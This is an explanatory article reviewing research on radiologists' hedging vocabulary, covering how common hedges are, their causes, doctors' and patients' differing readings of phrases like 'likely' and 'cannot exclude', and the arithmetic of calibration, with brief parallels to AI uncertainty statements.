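# Radiologists' hedging vocabulary as a model for AI expressions of uncertainty

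## What are hedges in radiology reports, and why do radiologists write them?

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Usually another doctor, called the referring clinician, orders the scan and treats the patient, and the radiologist answers that doctor's question in a written report. The image often doesn't settle the question, so radiologists use phrases that express partial belief, such as "likely", "may represent" and "cannot exclude". Researchers have been measuring how doctors use and understand these phrases for decades. Their results are now relevant to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write prose, because these systems also express uncertainty in words, often the same ones radiologists have long used with mixed success.

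Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes the report as a formal document with legal weight that commits the radiologist to an official interpretation. One of the earliest known examples is a letter about an abdominal X-ray that William J. Morton, a New York doctor, wrote to a colleague in May 1896. Brady finds its structure little different from that of prose reports today. Most reports have a findings section, where the radiologist lists what is visible, and a closing summary called the impression, where the radiologist explains what it means. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes the draft, and a fully qualified radiologist (the attending) edits and signs it. The main reader is the referring clinician, though patients increasingly see their reports too. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, calls the impression the only section that busy clinicians are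 sure to read.

An invented impression, for a CT scan of the chest, might run:

> 1. Opacity in the right lower lobe, likely pneumonia.
> 2. 6 mm nodule in the left upper lobe, which may represent a granuloma.
> 3. A small pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded.

An opacity is a pale patch where the lung should look dark, a granuloma is a small and usually harmless knot of old inflammation, and an embolism is a blood clot in the lung's arteries. Each line contains a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Hedges are one kind of diagnostic certainty phrase, and these phrases range from "diagnostic of" to "very unlikely". The choice of phrase can change the patient's care. In an example from MIT News, "possible pneumonia" leads to a follow-up CT, and "likely pneumonia" leads to antibiotics as well as the CT.

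It takes many cases to judge how well a radiologist hedges. If a radiologist writes "likely pneumonia" and the patient turns out not to have it, the word may still have been well chosen, because likely things sometimes don't happen. Suppose a radiologist labels 100 findings "75% likely". If about 75 of them turn out to be present, the radiologist is well calibrated, meaning the stated confidence matches how often the findings are present. The radiologist was overconfident if only 50 are present, and underconfident if 95 are. A well-calibrated report can still be unhelpful. If 40% of a group of patients have appendicitis, a radiologist who wrote "40% likely" for every one of them would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish those who have it from those who don't. Calibration is harder to check when the hedges are words, because someone first has to decide what percentage "likely"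 stands for.

### How common hedges are

In *Between Always and Never*, Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020) used a word-matching program to search 642,569 impressions that 171 radiologists had signed at one American teaching centre between 2011 and 2015. The program looked for about fifty terms that express uncertainty and found at least one in 33.8% of the impressions. "Likely" was the most common, followed by "could" and "versus" (as in "infection versus inflammation"). Chest imaging specialists hedged in 55.0% of their impressions, abdominal imaging specialists in 54.1%, and the general service in 29.5%. Rates for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%. Specialty does not fully explain this range, because radiologists within the same specialty also differed.

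Because a word list is a crude way to identify hedges, Callen and colleagues asked two radiologists who did not know how the program worked to mark samples of impressions as hedged or not. One marked 43% as hedged and the other 31%. The program's figure falls between the two, which offers some limited reassurance about its accuracy. Even the radiologists did not entirely agree on what counts as a hedge. On the impressions both had read, their kappa was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

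Lacson and colleagues (2018), in *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, searched the impressions of 5,598 abdominal reports from another academic hospital for 16 diagnostic certainty phrases and found at least one in 2,071 reports (37%). This is close to the third that Callen found, but the lists of phrases differ, and Lacson's included "diagnostic of", which isn't a hedge. Earlier surveys had found that radiologists and referring clinicians understand three of the 16 phrases, "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely", in much the same way. Only 119 of the 2,071 reports (6%) contained any of these three, and the share ranged from 0 to 14% among individual attendings.

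The vocabulary itself partly explains that 6%. All three of the well-understood phrases are near the ends of the scale, so a radiologist who thinks a diagnosis is 60% probable cannot honestly use any of them. They have to choose a phrase from the middle, where doctors agree less about meaning.

### Doubt in the image and gaps in the request

The most obvious reason to hedge is that the image is ambiguous. Brady notes that no imaging test is right every time, and that a report is usually an opinion based on limited information and may change as more arrives. The frequency studies fit this explanation. Lacson and colleagues found their three well-understood phrases more often in CT and MRI reports than in X-ray reports, as one would expect if radiologists commit themselves when the image shows more detail. The high rates for the chest and abdomen may also reflect the diseases found there and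 how closely the organs are packed.

Patient outcomes are better evidence of whether radiologists' doubt is warranted than how often they hedge. Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, followed up 983 adults who had a CT scan for suspected appendicitis at a Bangkok teaching hospital. They sorted the reports' impressions into negative, positive and indeterminate, where indeterminate meant that the radiologist neither affirmed the diagnosis nor ruled it out. Of the patients with negative reports, 0.8% had appendicitis, compared with 95.2% of those with positive reports and 35.5% of the 152 patients (15.5% of the total) with indeterminate reports. The radiologists' doubt was therefore informative, because it identified a group of patients whose diagnosis really was uncertain.

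Radiologists write some hedges because they lack clinical information about the patient. A shadow at the base of the lung can mean one thing in a patient with a fever and another in a patient who had surgery last week, and the radiologist may know neither fact. A hedge written for this reason is honest, though a phone call to the referring clinician might have made it unnecessary. Pritesh Patel of the University of Chicago analysed more than 44,000 reports and found hedging language more common where the clinician had given no meaningful reason for the exam, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, which does not give the size of the effect. McCoubrie likewise says that a good clinical history lets a radiologist reduce hedging or drop it altogether.

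### Fear of lawsuits

The evidence for a legal motive is mostly what practitioners say. A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) admits that some in the profession add caveats partly to avoid lawsuits. For *Sonographers’ perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, Watkin-Bennett and White (2026) interviewed six sonographers, who perform and report on ultrasound scans, in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Many of them felt pushed into ambiguous language. "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive," one said. The sample is tiny, sonographers are not radiologists, and people who worry about lawsuits had more reason to volunteer for the study. The worry has some basis, though, because the NHS body that handles negligence claims received 86 about radiology in 2006/07 and 523 in 2024/25.

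Hedging probably does not protect anyone. *Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report* (Berlin, 2009; first published in 2000) describes seven patients who received late cancer diagnoses after a vaguely worded report. All seven cases led to lawsuits against the radiologist. In one, a man had a chest X-ray before starting a job, and the radiologist wrote that a faint density was "probably an artifact, but if indicated, a repeat view is suggested". Two years later it was a tumour, and the case settled for $1 million. The other known settlement amounts were $900,000, $1.25 million and $1.5 million. In every case the referring clinicians said they would have acted much sooner if the wording had been stronger.

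The seven cases cannot show that hedging raises the risk of a lawsuit, because those clinicians had their own reasons to blame the wording and Berlin gives no count of vague reports that led to no lawsuit. The cases do show that hedging doesn't reliably protect radiologists from being sued. McCoubrie agrees, citing a 2019 article on malpractice by J. L. Mezrich. Fear of liability can still explain why radiologists hedge, since people take precautions out of fear even when the precautions don't work.

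### Inexperience and habit

There is little evidence that inexperience leads radiologists to hedge, though they often blame it. Callen and colleagues compared the 20 radiologists who read the most scans, whose experience ranged from under one year to 41 years, and found no significant link between years of practice and rate of hedging (correlation 0.19, p = 0.44). If anything, the more experienced radiologists hedged slightly more. Lacson and colleagues found no difference in the use of well-understood phrases between reports that attendings wrote alone and reports that trainees helped write. Both tests are weak and could have missed a real difference among beginners, because the first included only 20 radiologists, all already qualified, and attendings edit trainees' drafts before signing them.

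The evidence that radiologists hedge out of habit is somewhat better. Differences between patients probably don't fully explain why one radiologist hedges in 20% of reports and another in 55%. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to change the habit through teaching at a hospital in Karachi. Before the first session, 40 reports contained 82 diagnostic certainty phrases, about two per report. A month after it, 50 reports contained 47, and after a second session the following year, 50 reports contained 57. Phrases of middling certainty, such as "possible" and "may represent", fell from 52 to 26 after the first session and numbered 28 after the second.

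If an hour or so of teaching can halve the hedges, the images presumably did not require many of them. But the samples were small, and the cases and the radiologists differed from one round to the next. More seriously, Zafar and colleagues did not check the diagnoses, so we can't know from their count of phrases whether radiologists who dropped their hedges after a lecture became clearer or only overconfident.

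### Hedging when sure

Many radiologists use the word "hedging" only as a criticism. McCoubrie contrasts proper expression of uncertainty with "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment", and Brady repeats a joke that the specialty's logo should be a weasel eating a waffle under a hedge. Maglaya's *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain* reports a 2017 complaint by Jenny Hoang, then a radiologist at Duke University, that some radiologists write "likely" or "may represent" when they have no real doubt about the diagnosis. They also describe normal scans with phrases like "no definite" abnormality. Hoang says this false impression of doubt leads to delayed treatment, needless tests and doctors spending time on the phone to find out what the report meant.

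Some stock phrases are so overused that some readers doubt they mean anything. Brady cites a survey by Lee and Whitehead on "clinical correlation recommended", a request to interpret the scan in light of the patient's symptoms. In the survey, 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists thought the phrase was meaningless, a hedge, or an attempt to shift responsibility.

The Bangkok study allows a rough estimate of how often radiologists hedge when they are nearly sure. Two radiologists reread the text of the 152 indeterminate reports, without looking at the scans, and tried to work out what each author had meant. They concluded that 33 of the reports meant a normal appendix, with less than a 10% chance of appendicitis, including one that said "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. On this evidence, about a fifth of the hedged impressions came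 from radiologists who were fairly confident that the patient didn't have appendicitis. The true share could be higher, because Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues left a report in the indeterminate group whenever the two readers disagreed, or lower, because nobody asked the original radiologists what they had meant.

### The case for hedging

The remaining 119 reports are the reason not to ban hedges. Bruno, Petscavage-Thomas and Abujudeh (2017), in *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report*, argue that radiologists face considerable diagnostic uncertainty more often than not and need to communicate it well, which reports have often failed to do. Similarly, *Diagnostic Uncertainty & Improving Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology* (DeSimone, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the Association of Academic Radiology, recommends ways to reduce uncertainty and to convey any that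 remains to clinicians and patients.

Even Berlin's lawsuits support this position, on a close reading. Berlin complains that none of the seven radiologists wrote "carcinoma is possible" or "carcinoma should be considered", both of which are hedges. The reports did not plainly state the doubt that mattered, and several offered mild reassurance instead ("probably an artifact", "probably chronic"). Stating the same opinions more firmly would have made the reports worse.

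In Bangkok, 53 of the 119 patients whose reports stayed indeterminate had appendicitis and 66 did not. If hedging had been banned, their radiologists would have had to write yes or no. Their guesses would no doubt have been better than chance, but the surgeon could not have told them from firm diagnoses.

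## Do doctors agree on what "likely" and similar phrases mean?

An honest hedge helps the referring clinician only if both doctors take the words to mean roughly the same thing. If a radiologist writes "likely appendicitis" with 80% in mind and the surgeon reads it as 55%, the surgeon may order another test even though the radiologist thought the question was nearly settled. Researchers have surveyed doctors about what such phrases mean since at least 2000, and the results look contradictory. In one often-cited survey, radiologists and referring clinicians agreed on one of 15 phrases, while in another, radiologists and emergency doctors agreed on 17 of 18.

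Studies reach conflicting conclusions largely because they asked different questions and measured agreement differently. Doctors broadly agree on which phrases are stronger, and radiologists as a group interpret most phrases much as other doctors do. But individual doctors differ, sometimes widely, on how probable a diagnosis is when a given phrase is used to describe it.

### Putting a probability on a phrase

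Hobby and colleagues (2000) took the 18 most common expressions of probability from a series of radiology reports and asked 11 doctors what probability each one conveyed. The group included three radiologists, three rheumatologists and five orthopaedic surgeons. They answered on a visual analogue scale, a line with an extreme at each end, and could mark any point along it, so the scale could record even small differences. For many of the expressions, the probabilities varied considerably from doctor to doctor.

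Hobby's team also retested every doctor on four occasions, at least a week apart, and found that individual doctors' answers varied considerably over time. A doctor who reads "possible" as 30% one week and 50% the next will sometimes disagree with a colleague even if their average readings are the same. Some of the disagreement in one-off surveys is therefore probably noise rather than a lasting difference in how doctors understand the words.

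It is unclear how much of it is noise, because 11 people is a small sample and other research conflicts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review that covers many fields besides medicine, cites several earlier reviews that found that each person is consistent and that only different people vary. It also cites studies that dispute this, on the grounds that people read the same word differently in different contexts.

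The doctors in Hobby's study were most consistent on "absent", "excludes", "unlikely", "probable", "certain" and "definite". Four of these leave little or no room for doubt, so agreement on them is unsurprising. Agreement on "unlikely" and "probable" is more interesting because they are hedges.

Later evidence suggests less agreement on "probable". Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, listed it among the terms that radiologists and other doctors read differently. At an American army hospital, trainees took it to mean a lower probability than their seniors did, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists, emergency physicians see eye-to-eye when using common reporting language*.

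### Ranking phrases by strength

Khorasani and colleagues (2003) did without numbers. They asked radiologists and referring clinicians to rank a list of common phrases from most to least certain, and found poor agreement. The two groups agreed on only one of 15 phrases, "diagnostic of", according to Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*. (Accounts of the survey differ slightly: Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, put the number of phrases at 12.)

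Lacson and colleagues, in *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, report that Khorasani's radiologists agreed with one another most on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely". This doesn't contradict Farmer, because radiologists can agree among themselves about a phrase and still differ from the clinicians who read it. But the three phrases Lacson treated as well understood have unequal support. "Diagnostic of" did well both within and between the groups. The support for "unlikely" comes more from agreement among radiologists, though Hobby's mixed group of doctors was also consistent on it. "Represents" did well in a separate survey of radiologists and primary care doctors.

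Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022, *Communication in radiology*) used a variation of Khorasani's task at a cancer centre in São Paulo, asking 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors to place ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was again poor, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35, but the two groups' averages were close. "Compatible" averaged 9.21 among radiologists and 9.24 among referring doctors, and "unlikely" averaged 2.66 and 2.85.

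The one exception was the order of "suspicious" and "possible". The radiologists rated "suspicious" (8.20) well above "possible" (6.93), while the referring doctors rated "possible" (7.79) slightly above "suspicious" (7.44). On these figures, if a radiologist changed "possible" to "suspicious" to express more concern, the average referring doctor at the hospital would not understand it that way. The respondents presumably saw Portuguese words, so the reversal may not carry over to English.

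The São Paulo averages also show that many doctors didn't rank the terms strictly. Ranks from 1 to 10 without ties add up to 55, but the averages add up to about 64 in both groups, so many respondents must have given the same high number to several terms. They apparently saw some of the phrases as near-synonyms.

Ranking studies can understate agreement when phrases are near-synonyms. If two doctors both think that "probably" and "suggestive of" mean about 75%, they have to rank the two phrases more or less at random, and will choose opposite orders about half the time. Lakhani and colleagues make a similar objection to Khorasani's survey, saying that it is difficult to rank 12 terms consistently. The survey's finding of agreement on only one phrase in 15 therefore probably makes doctors look more confused about the vocabulary than they are.

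### Choosing a phrase for a probability

Shinagare and colleagues (2019) described six levels of certainty to radiologists at an academic hospital and asked which of 16 phrases they preferred for each level. Of the 239 radiologists invited, 142 answered.

| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | "consistent with" | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | "highly suggestive of" | 46.5% |
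| High likelihood | "most likely" | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | "may represent" | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | "unlikely" | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | "very unlikely" | 40.1% |

Just over half of the radiologists preferred "may represent", and no other phrase had majority support. For high likelihood, fewer than a third preferred the most popular phrase.

Shinagare and colleagues summed up the agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

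alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and about 0 if their answers match no more often than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of judgements. Shinagare's radiologists scored 0.217, so they disagreed 78% as much as they would have by chance. If two answers drawn at random from the whole survey named different phrases 90% of the time, for example, then two radiologists describing the same level of certainty would have chosen different phrases about 70% of the time (0.783 × 90%).

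Radiologists can disagree about which phrase to choose and still be understood. If one radiologist writes "likely" for a 75% probability and another writes "probably", a clinician who reads both words as 75% will understand them both. Shinagare's cluster analysis found six groups of phrases that radiologists used for similar levels of certainty, so they did have some shared sense of which phrases belong together. The survey also asked only for a preferred phrase, and a radiologist who prefers "most likely" may well write "probably" on another day.

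Conversely, every radiologist in a department might use the same phrase for a 95% probability while every clinician reads it as 60%. Alpha would then be perfect, but the reports would consistently mislead clinicians. Research on verbal probabilities therefore has to measure speakers and readers separately. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, treats speakers' choice of words as a source of uncertainty in addition to the variation in how people interpret them.

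### The evidence that doctors understand each other

The most optimistic survey is by Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*. They asked radiologists and emergency doctors at Madigan Army Medical Center in Washington state what probability each of 18 common phrases conveyed. The doctors chose between less than 10%, about 25%, about 50%, about 75% and more than 90%. Of those invited, 32 of 39 radiologists and 42 of 61 emergency doctors responded, which is a good rate for a survey of doctors. Both groups included trainees.

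The radiologists and emergency doctors differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which the radiologists took to mean a higher probability. Grant's team concluded that "ordinary professional language has the potential to reliably communicate diagnostic certainty", as quoted in Health Imaging.

On its own, the finding about "compatible with" could be a fluke. Its p-value was 0.02, and if the two groups read all 18 phrases alike, 18 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 30% of the time. But *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which covered seven American academic centres, also found the phrase to be an exception. A plausible explanation is that radiologists give "compatible with" a stronger meaning than its literal one. In ordinary English, a scan is compatible with pneumonia if nothing in it contradicts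 pneumonia, and it could be compatible with several other diseases too. But the radiologists in Lakhani's survey put the phrase in the top group, with "diagnostic of". An emergency doctor who takes the words literally will therefore read less confidence into them than the radiologist intended.

The two departments did not differ significantly on the other 17 phrases. With 74 respondents, a large difference between the group averages would probably have shown up, so this is decent evidence that the departments were close on average. It doesn't prove that they agreed, especially with a sample this small.

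Finding no difference between the two groups is much better evidence that their averages were close than that any particular radiologist and emergency doctor were. Suppose half of the radiologists read "suspicious for" as 50% and the other half read it as 90%, and the emergency doctors are split in the same way. Both groups average 70%, so a test that compares the averages finds no difference. But a radiologist and an emergency doctor picked at random have a 50% chance of being 40 points apart. A patient's report usually passes from one radiologist to one treating doctor, so the differences between individuals matter more for the patient than the difference between the averages.

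The seven-centre survey, which let doctors answer with any percentage, found a milder version of this pattern. The differences between the averages for radiologists and emergency doctors were often statistically significant but small, while answers within each group varied widely. *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* concludes that doctors should avoid these phrases or define them where possible. This is nearly the opposite of Grant's conclusion, although the two surveys had similar results for the group averages.

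Whitehead and colleagues had found an intermediate level of agreement. They asked 33 radiologists and 67 other respondents, some of them medical students, to give percentage ranges for words and phrases in reports. Most radiologists and non-radiologists agreed on 26 of the 36 items, though the exact percentages varied somewhat. The list of disputed items is less certain. Lee and Whitehead (2017) later published a journal article under the same title, apparently about the same 100 questionnaires. According to a summary of *Radiology Reports* on the trade site HealthManagement, the article counted 25 agreements and 11 disputes. Only three items ("evidence of", "normal" and "mildly limited") are on both lists of disputed terms. The later list omits "probable" and "suggestive of" and adds "diagnostic of", "consistent with", "compatible with" and "may represent".

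If the two lists do come from the same answers, the analysts must have changed how they decided what counts as agreement. It would be unwise to call any phrase safe or unsafe based on either list. The clearest reason for caution is "diagnostic of", the one phrase on which Khorasani's two groups agreed.

### Same order, different sizes

Two doctors can rank phrases identically and still mean very different things by one of them. Here are the probabilities that two imaginary doctors attach to five phrases:

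| Phrase | Radiologist | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| "diagnostic of" | 98% | 98% |
| "likely" | 80% | 55% |
| "may represent" | 40% | 40% |
| "unlikely" | 10% | 10% |
| "very unlikely" | 3% | 3% |

The radiologist and the surgeon put the five phrases in the same order, so a ranking survey would show perfect agreement even though they are 25 points apart on "likely". If the surgeon operates only when the probability of appendicitis is above 70% and otherwise orders another test, the radiologist's "likely appendicitis" leads to another test, even though the radiologist's estimate was above 70%. "Likely" is also the hedge that radiologists use most, so a gap there would affect more patients than a gap on a rare phrase.

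Disagreement about the order of phrases is comparatively harmless when doctors roughly agree on the probability each one conveys. If one doctor reads "probably" as 76% and "suggestive of" as 74%, and a colleague reads them the other way round, a ranking survey records a disagreement that would hardly ever change a patient's treatment. For medical purposes, researchers most need to measure the size of the differences, which they can't do with rankings.

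Surveys that use answer bands, such as Grant's and Lakhani's, do measure the size of disagreements, but crudely. A doctor who thinks "likely" means 64% and another who thinks it means 82% would both tick "about 75%", the nearest option, and so would appear to agree. Two doctors who think it means 62% and 63% would tick different boxes despite nearly agreeing. The first problem is more serious here because it can make a department seem to agree more than it does.

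Even with bands, radiologists disagree somewhat in ways the averages don't show. Lakhani and colleagues asked 107 radiologists at a Philadelphia teaching hospital to sort 26 terms into the same five bands, scored from 1 (less than 10%) to 5 (more than 90%). From the 54 responses, they concluded that radiologists are fairly consistent when given a five-point scale. This is clearly true for some terms, such as "very unlikely", which every respondent put in the lowest band.

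On a scale where 3 stands for about 50% and 4 for about 75%, the radiologists gave "likely" an average score of 3.67, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers spread around the average) of 0.52. These figures imply that roughly a third of the radiologists took "likely" to mean about 50%, while most of the others took it to mean about 75%. Because of this kind of spread, *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), which covers both radiologists and language models, represents each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number.

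### Shared habits and missing patients

Grant's result may also have been good because the doctors all worked in the same hospital, which Grant's team listed as a limitation of the study. People who read each other's reports and speak on the phone can learn what a colleague means by "probable". An outside radiologist reading scans remotely for the same emergency department would not have had that chance.

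Shared habits can't be the main explanation, though. Shinagare's 142 radiologists also worked for one institution and still chose different phrases, and da Silva's low kappa values came from a single cancer centre. In the seven-centre survey, the two professions were close on average even though many of the doctors had never worked together. Differences in task and statistic seem to explain more of the variation between the surveys than differences in hospital. None of the surveys ran a better test, which would let doctors give any percentage they liked and compare pairs who work together with pairs who don't.

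Most of the surveys also presented phrases without describing a patient. In practice, a clinician reads "likely" next to the name of a disease and already has some idea of how common that disease is in similar patients. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites evidence that this background rate affects how people interpret verbal probabilities. Two doctors who give the same number for "likely" in a questionnaire might therefore disagree about a real report, because one has examined the patient and the other has seen only the scan. A surgeon might take "likely appendicitis" to mean 90% in a young man with typical pain and 60% in a patient whose symptoms suggest something else.

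## What does "cannot exclude" tell a reader?

"Cannot exclude" is the hardest of the common hedges to interpret. "Likely" and "unlikely" at least show which way the radiologist leans. Taken literally, "a small pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" means only that the probability of an embolism is above zero, which is almost always true because no scan catches everything. The referring clinician usually knows this already. As a radiologist argues in KevinMD's *It's time for radiologists to stop hedging* (2015), an emergency doctor orders the scan because she can't rule out an embolism without it.

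Any information "cannot exclude" carries comes from the radiologist's decision to write it in this report and not in others, so how much it carries depends on the radiologist's habits.

### The arithmetic

Suppose three hypothetical radiologists each report on 1,000 patients, 100 with a disease and 900 without it. Radiologist A writes "cannot exclude" for 80% of the patients with the disease and 40% of those without it. Radiologist B writes it in every report. Radiologist C usually names the disease outright when it is present and uses "cannot exclude" mostly as a cautious way of saying "normal", so the phrase appears for 20% of the patients with the disease and 40% of those without it.

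| Radiologist | Diseased patients with the phrase | Healthy patients with the phrase | Chance of disease when the phrase appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 360 | 80 ÷ 440 = 18% |
| B | 100 | 900 | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| C | 20 | 360 | 20 ÷ 380 = 5% |

The same words nearly double the probability, leave it alone or halve it. The general rule is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how often the phrase appears in diseased patients ÷ how often it appears in healthy ones)

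The ratio in brackets is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The odds start at 1 to 9, so A's phrase raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Even A's phrase doesn't stand for a fixed probability. If A used "cannot exclude" in the same way for other diseases, it would mean about 2% for a disease that 1% of patients have, and 57% for one that 40% have.

The clinician can't tell from the words which kind of radiologist wrote them. The signature helps only a clinician who knows how that radiologist's earlier patients turned out, and a hospital may have dozens of radiologists (39 wrote the reports in the Bangkok appendicitis study). Suppose a clinician receives 1,000 reports each from A and B and doesn't distinguish between them. The phrase appears in 1,440 of the reports, and 180 of those patients (12.5%) have the disease. B's habit has made A's more selective use of the phrase less useful.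 Jenny Hoang complains in Radiology Business' *Rad reports should not include 'cannot exclude'* that the phrase is so common that referring doctors may roll their eyes at it, which is a reasonable reaction if many of their radiologists write like B.

An AI chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes works like B's phrase. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and every answer carries the notice, an answer with the notice still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the notice doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. It can correct a new user who thought the chatbot was always right, but only once. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist in Philadelphia, makes a similar point on The Health Care Blog about a stock reminder that a CT scan of the neck does not exclude ligament injury. He says the reminder no longer teaches the reader anything by the second reading. Researchers have run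 experiments on a separate question, how people react to AI hedges that do vary from answer to answer.

In the Bangkok study, Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues counted how often radiologists used indeterminate wording, but pooled "cannot be excluded" with terms such as "possible", "borderline" and "equivocal". Such wording appeared for 13.7% of the patients who had appendicitis and 16.6% of those who did not, a ratio of 0.83. On average, these hedges lowered the chance of appendicitis only slightly, from 40% to 35.5%. The surgeon learned little from them except that the radiologist had not committed to an answer.

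### How doctors and patients read it

Andrew Gunn, a radiologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked on two surveys of what readers think such phrases mean. Both used the same ten phrases about metastatic disease (cancer that has spread from where it started) and the same five answer choices: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–99% and 100%.

*Jargon Plagues Radiology Reports, Including About Cancers* (Medscape Medical News, 2017) describes the earlier survey, which compared radiologists with primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital. The radiologists read five of the ten phrases, including "consistent with" and "suspicious for", as significantly more certain than the primary care doctors did. "I don't even know if radiologists know what most of these terms mean," Gunn told Medscape. The two groups were fairly close on "cannot exclude", which was not one of the five. Many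 in both groups put it in the lowest band, along with "may represent".

The later survey, *Interpretive Differences Between Patients and Radiologists Regarding the Diagnostic Confidence* (Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues, 2017), found significant differences between the two groups on most of the phrases. Patients ranked "probably metastatic disease" as the most likely, while radiologists ranked it sixth. Radiologists ranked "diagnostic for metastatic disease" first, and patients ranked it third. A plausible reason is that patients use "probably" every day and seldom see "diagnostic for". Both groups again gave "cannot exclude" the lowest likelihood.

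Readers who agree that "cannot exclude" belongs in the lowest band may still have very different probabilities in mind, because that band covers both 1% and 20%. For a dangerous disease, a doctor might send the patient home at 1% but order another scan at 20%.

The survey by Lakhani and colleagues, which had narrower bands at the bottom of its scale, did find disagreement. Radiologists gave "not excluded" an average of 1.56 on the five-point scale, where 1 meant less than 10% and 2 meant about 25%. The standard deviation was 0.74, the largest for any of the 26 terms. It could not have been much above 0.5 if everyone had chosen one of the bottom two bands, so at least a few radiologists must have taken "not excluded" to mean 50% or more. For example, the figures fit a split of 59% in the lowest band, 26% in the next and 15% in the middle.

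Patients also seem to find the phrase more worrying than radiologists do, even though both groups ranked it last. The figures come from conference talks about Mityul's survey and may differ slightly from the published ones. *Patients' Interpretations of Radiology Reports* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2016) gives an average score of 2.23 for "cannot exclude" among the 115 patients, on a five-point scale from 1 to 5. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) gives a range of 1.6 to 1.9 for the radiologists.

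The patients gave "suspicious for" an average score of only 2.41, so they barely distinguished it from "cannot exclude". The radiologists scored it at 3.1 to 3.4, well above "cannot exclude". A patient who reads both phrases in a report may not notice that "suspicious for" expresses real concern and "cannot exclude" very little. About two thirds of these patients had completed college, and patients with less education may find the phrases even harder to understand.

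Questionnaire numbers also don't show whether patients understand what a report means for them. Jennifer Kemp, a radiologist in Denver, told Medscape Medical News that when her husband had rectal cancer, terms such as "can't rule out" left him "confused and dumbfounded" even though she was there to explain his reports. His experience seems common. *Patient experience of imaging reports*, a systematic review, found nine studies in which patients struggled to understand their reports. In two studies of online discussion forums, 26% to 29% of queries were about what a report meant.

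### Should radiologists stop using it?

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who wrote a book on radiology reports, advises colleagues to avoid "cannot exclude" and "cannot rule out" because they are ambiguous, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Report Best Practices* (2016). Jha, who trained under Langlotz, is harsher. He writes that clinicians already know no scan excludes anything with absolute certainty, so a radiologist who says so "throws the ball back in their court, legally". KevinMD translates the phrase as "we do not wish to share your risk."

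The Bangkok reports fit this complaint but don't prove it. Of the reports that stayed indeterminate when two radiologists reread them, 32.8% also asked the surgeon to correlate the scan with the clinical picture, compared with 6.3% of negative reports and 0.9% of positive ones. Radiologists who wanted to pass on responsibility would make this request, but so would radiologists who were unsure, since the surgeon can examine the patient and they usually can't.

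Siriphiphatcharoen's team also suspects that imprecise wording led to unnecessary operations. Surgeons operated on 73 of the patients whose reports stayed indeterminate, and at least 20 of those 73 did not have appendicitis. But the doubt in these reports seemed genuine, so clearer wording might not have prevented the operations. The 33 patients whose reports the two readers reclassified as negative are a better test. At most 16 of them had surgery, because only 16 of the 512 patients in the negative group after the rereading did.

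Jha says it is "better to be wrong than vague", because clinicians who know that a diagnosis was wrong can move on to the next one. This is doubtful advice when the disease is dangerous, since they may find out too late. If missing a spinal infection does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary MRI scan, the MRI is worth doing whenever the probability of infection is above about 2%. A radiologist who puts the probability at 5% and writes "normal" has given the most likely answer, but the patient doesn't get a worthwhile scan.

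The best defence of "cannot exclude" is that it can alert a clinician to a dangerous diagnosis they might not have considered, or might have thought the scan had ruled out. *Transabdominal ultrasound for positive, negative, and equivocal ovarian and tubal torsion* defends equivocal reports in a similar way. Torsion is a twisting that can cut off the blood supply to an ovary, and a girl can lose the ovary if doctors miss it. When the researchers counted every equivocal ultrasound as positive, the test caught the most cases, but a smaller share of its positive results were correct. Doctors watched the girls with equivocal results or sent them for an MRI if there was little other reason to suspect torsion, and operated if there was strong reason to. Equivocal reports therefore helped guard against missed cases without sending every girl to surgery.

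Hoang wants radiologists to keep the warning but stop using the phrase "cannot exclude". Her example is the impression "most likely represents pneumonia. Cannot exclude malignancy." She would have the radiologist write that pneumonia is most likely, that the patient has risk factors for cancer, and that a repeat scan in six weeks would help to find any mass hidden behind the pneumonia. This version gives the clinician a reason for concern and a next step, but not the probability of cancer.

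### Three messages in one phrase

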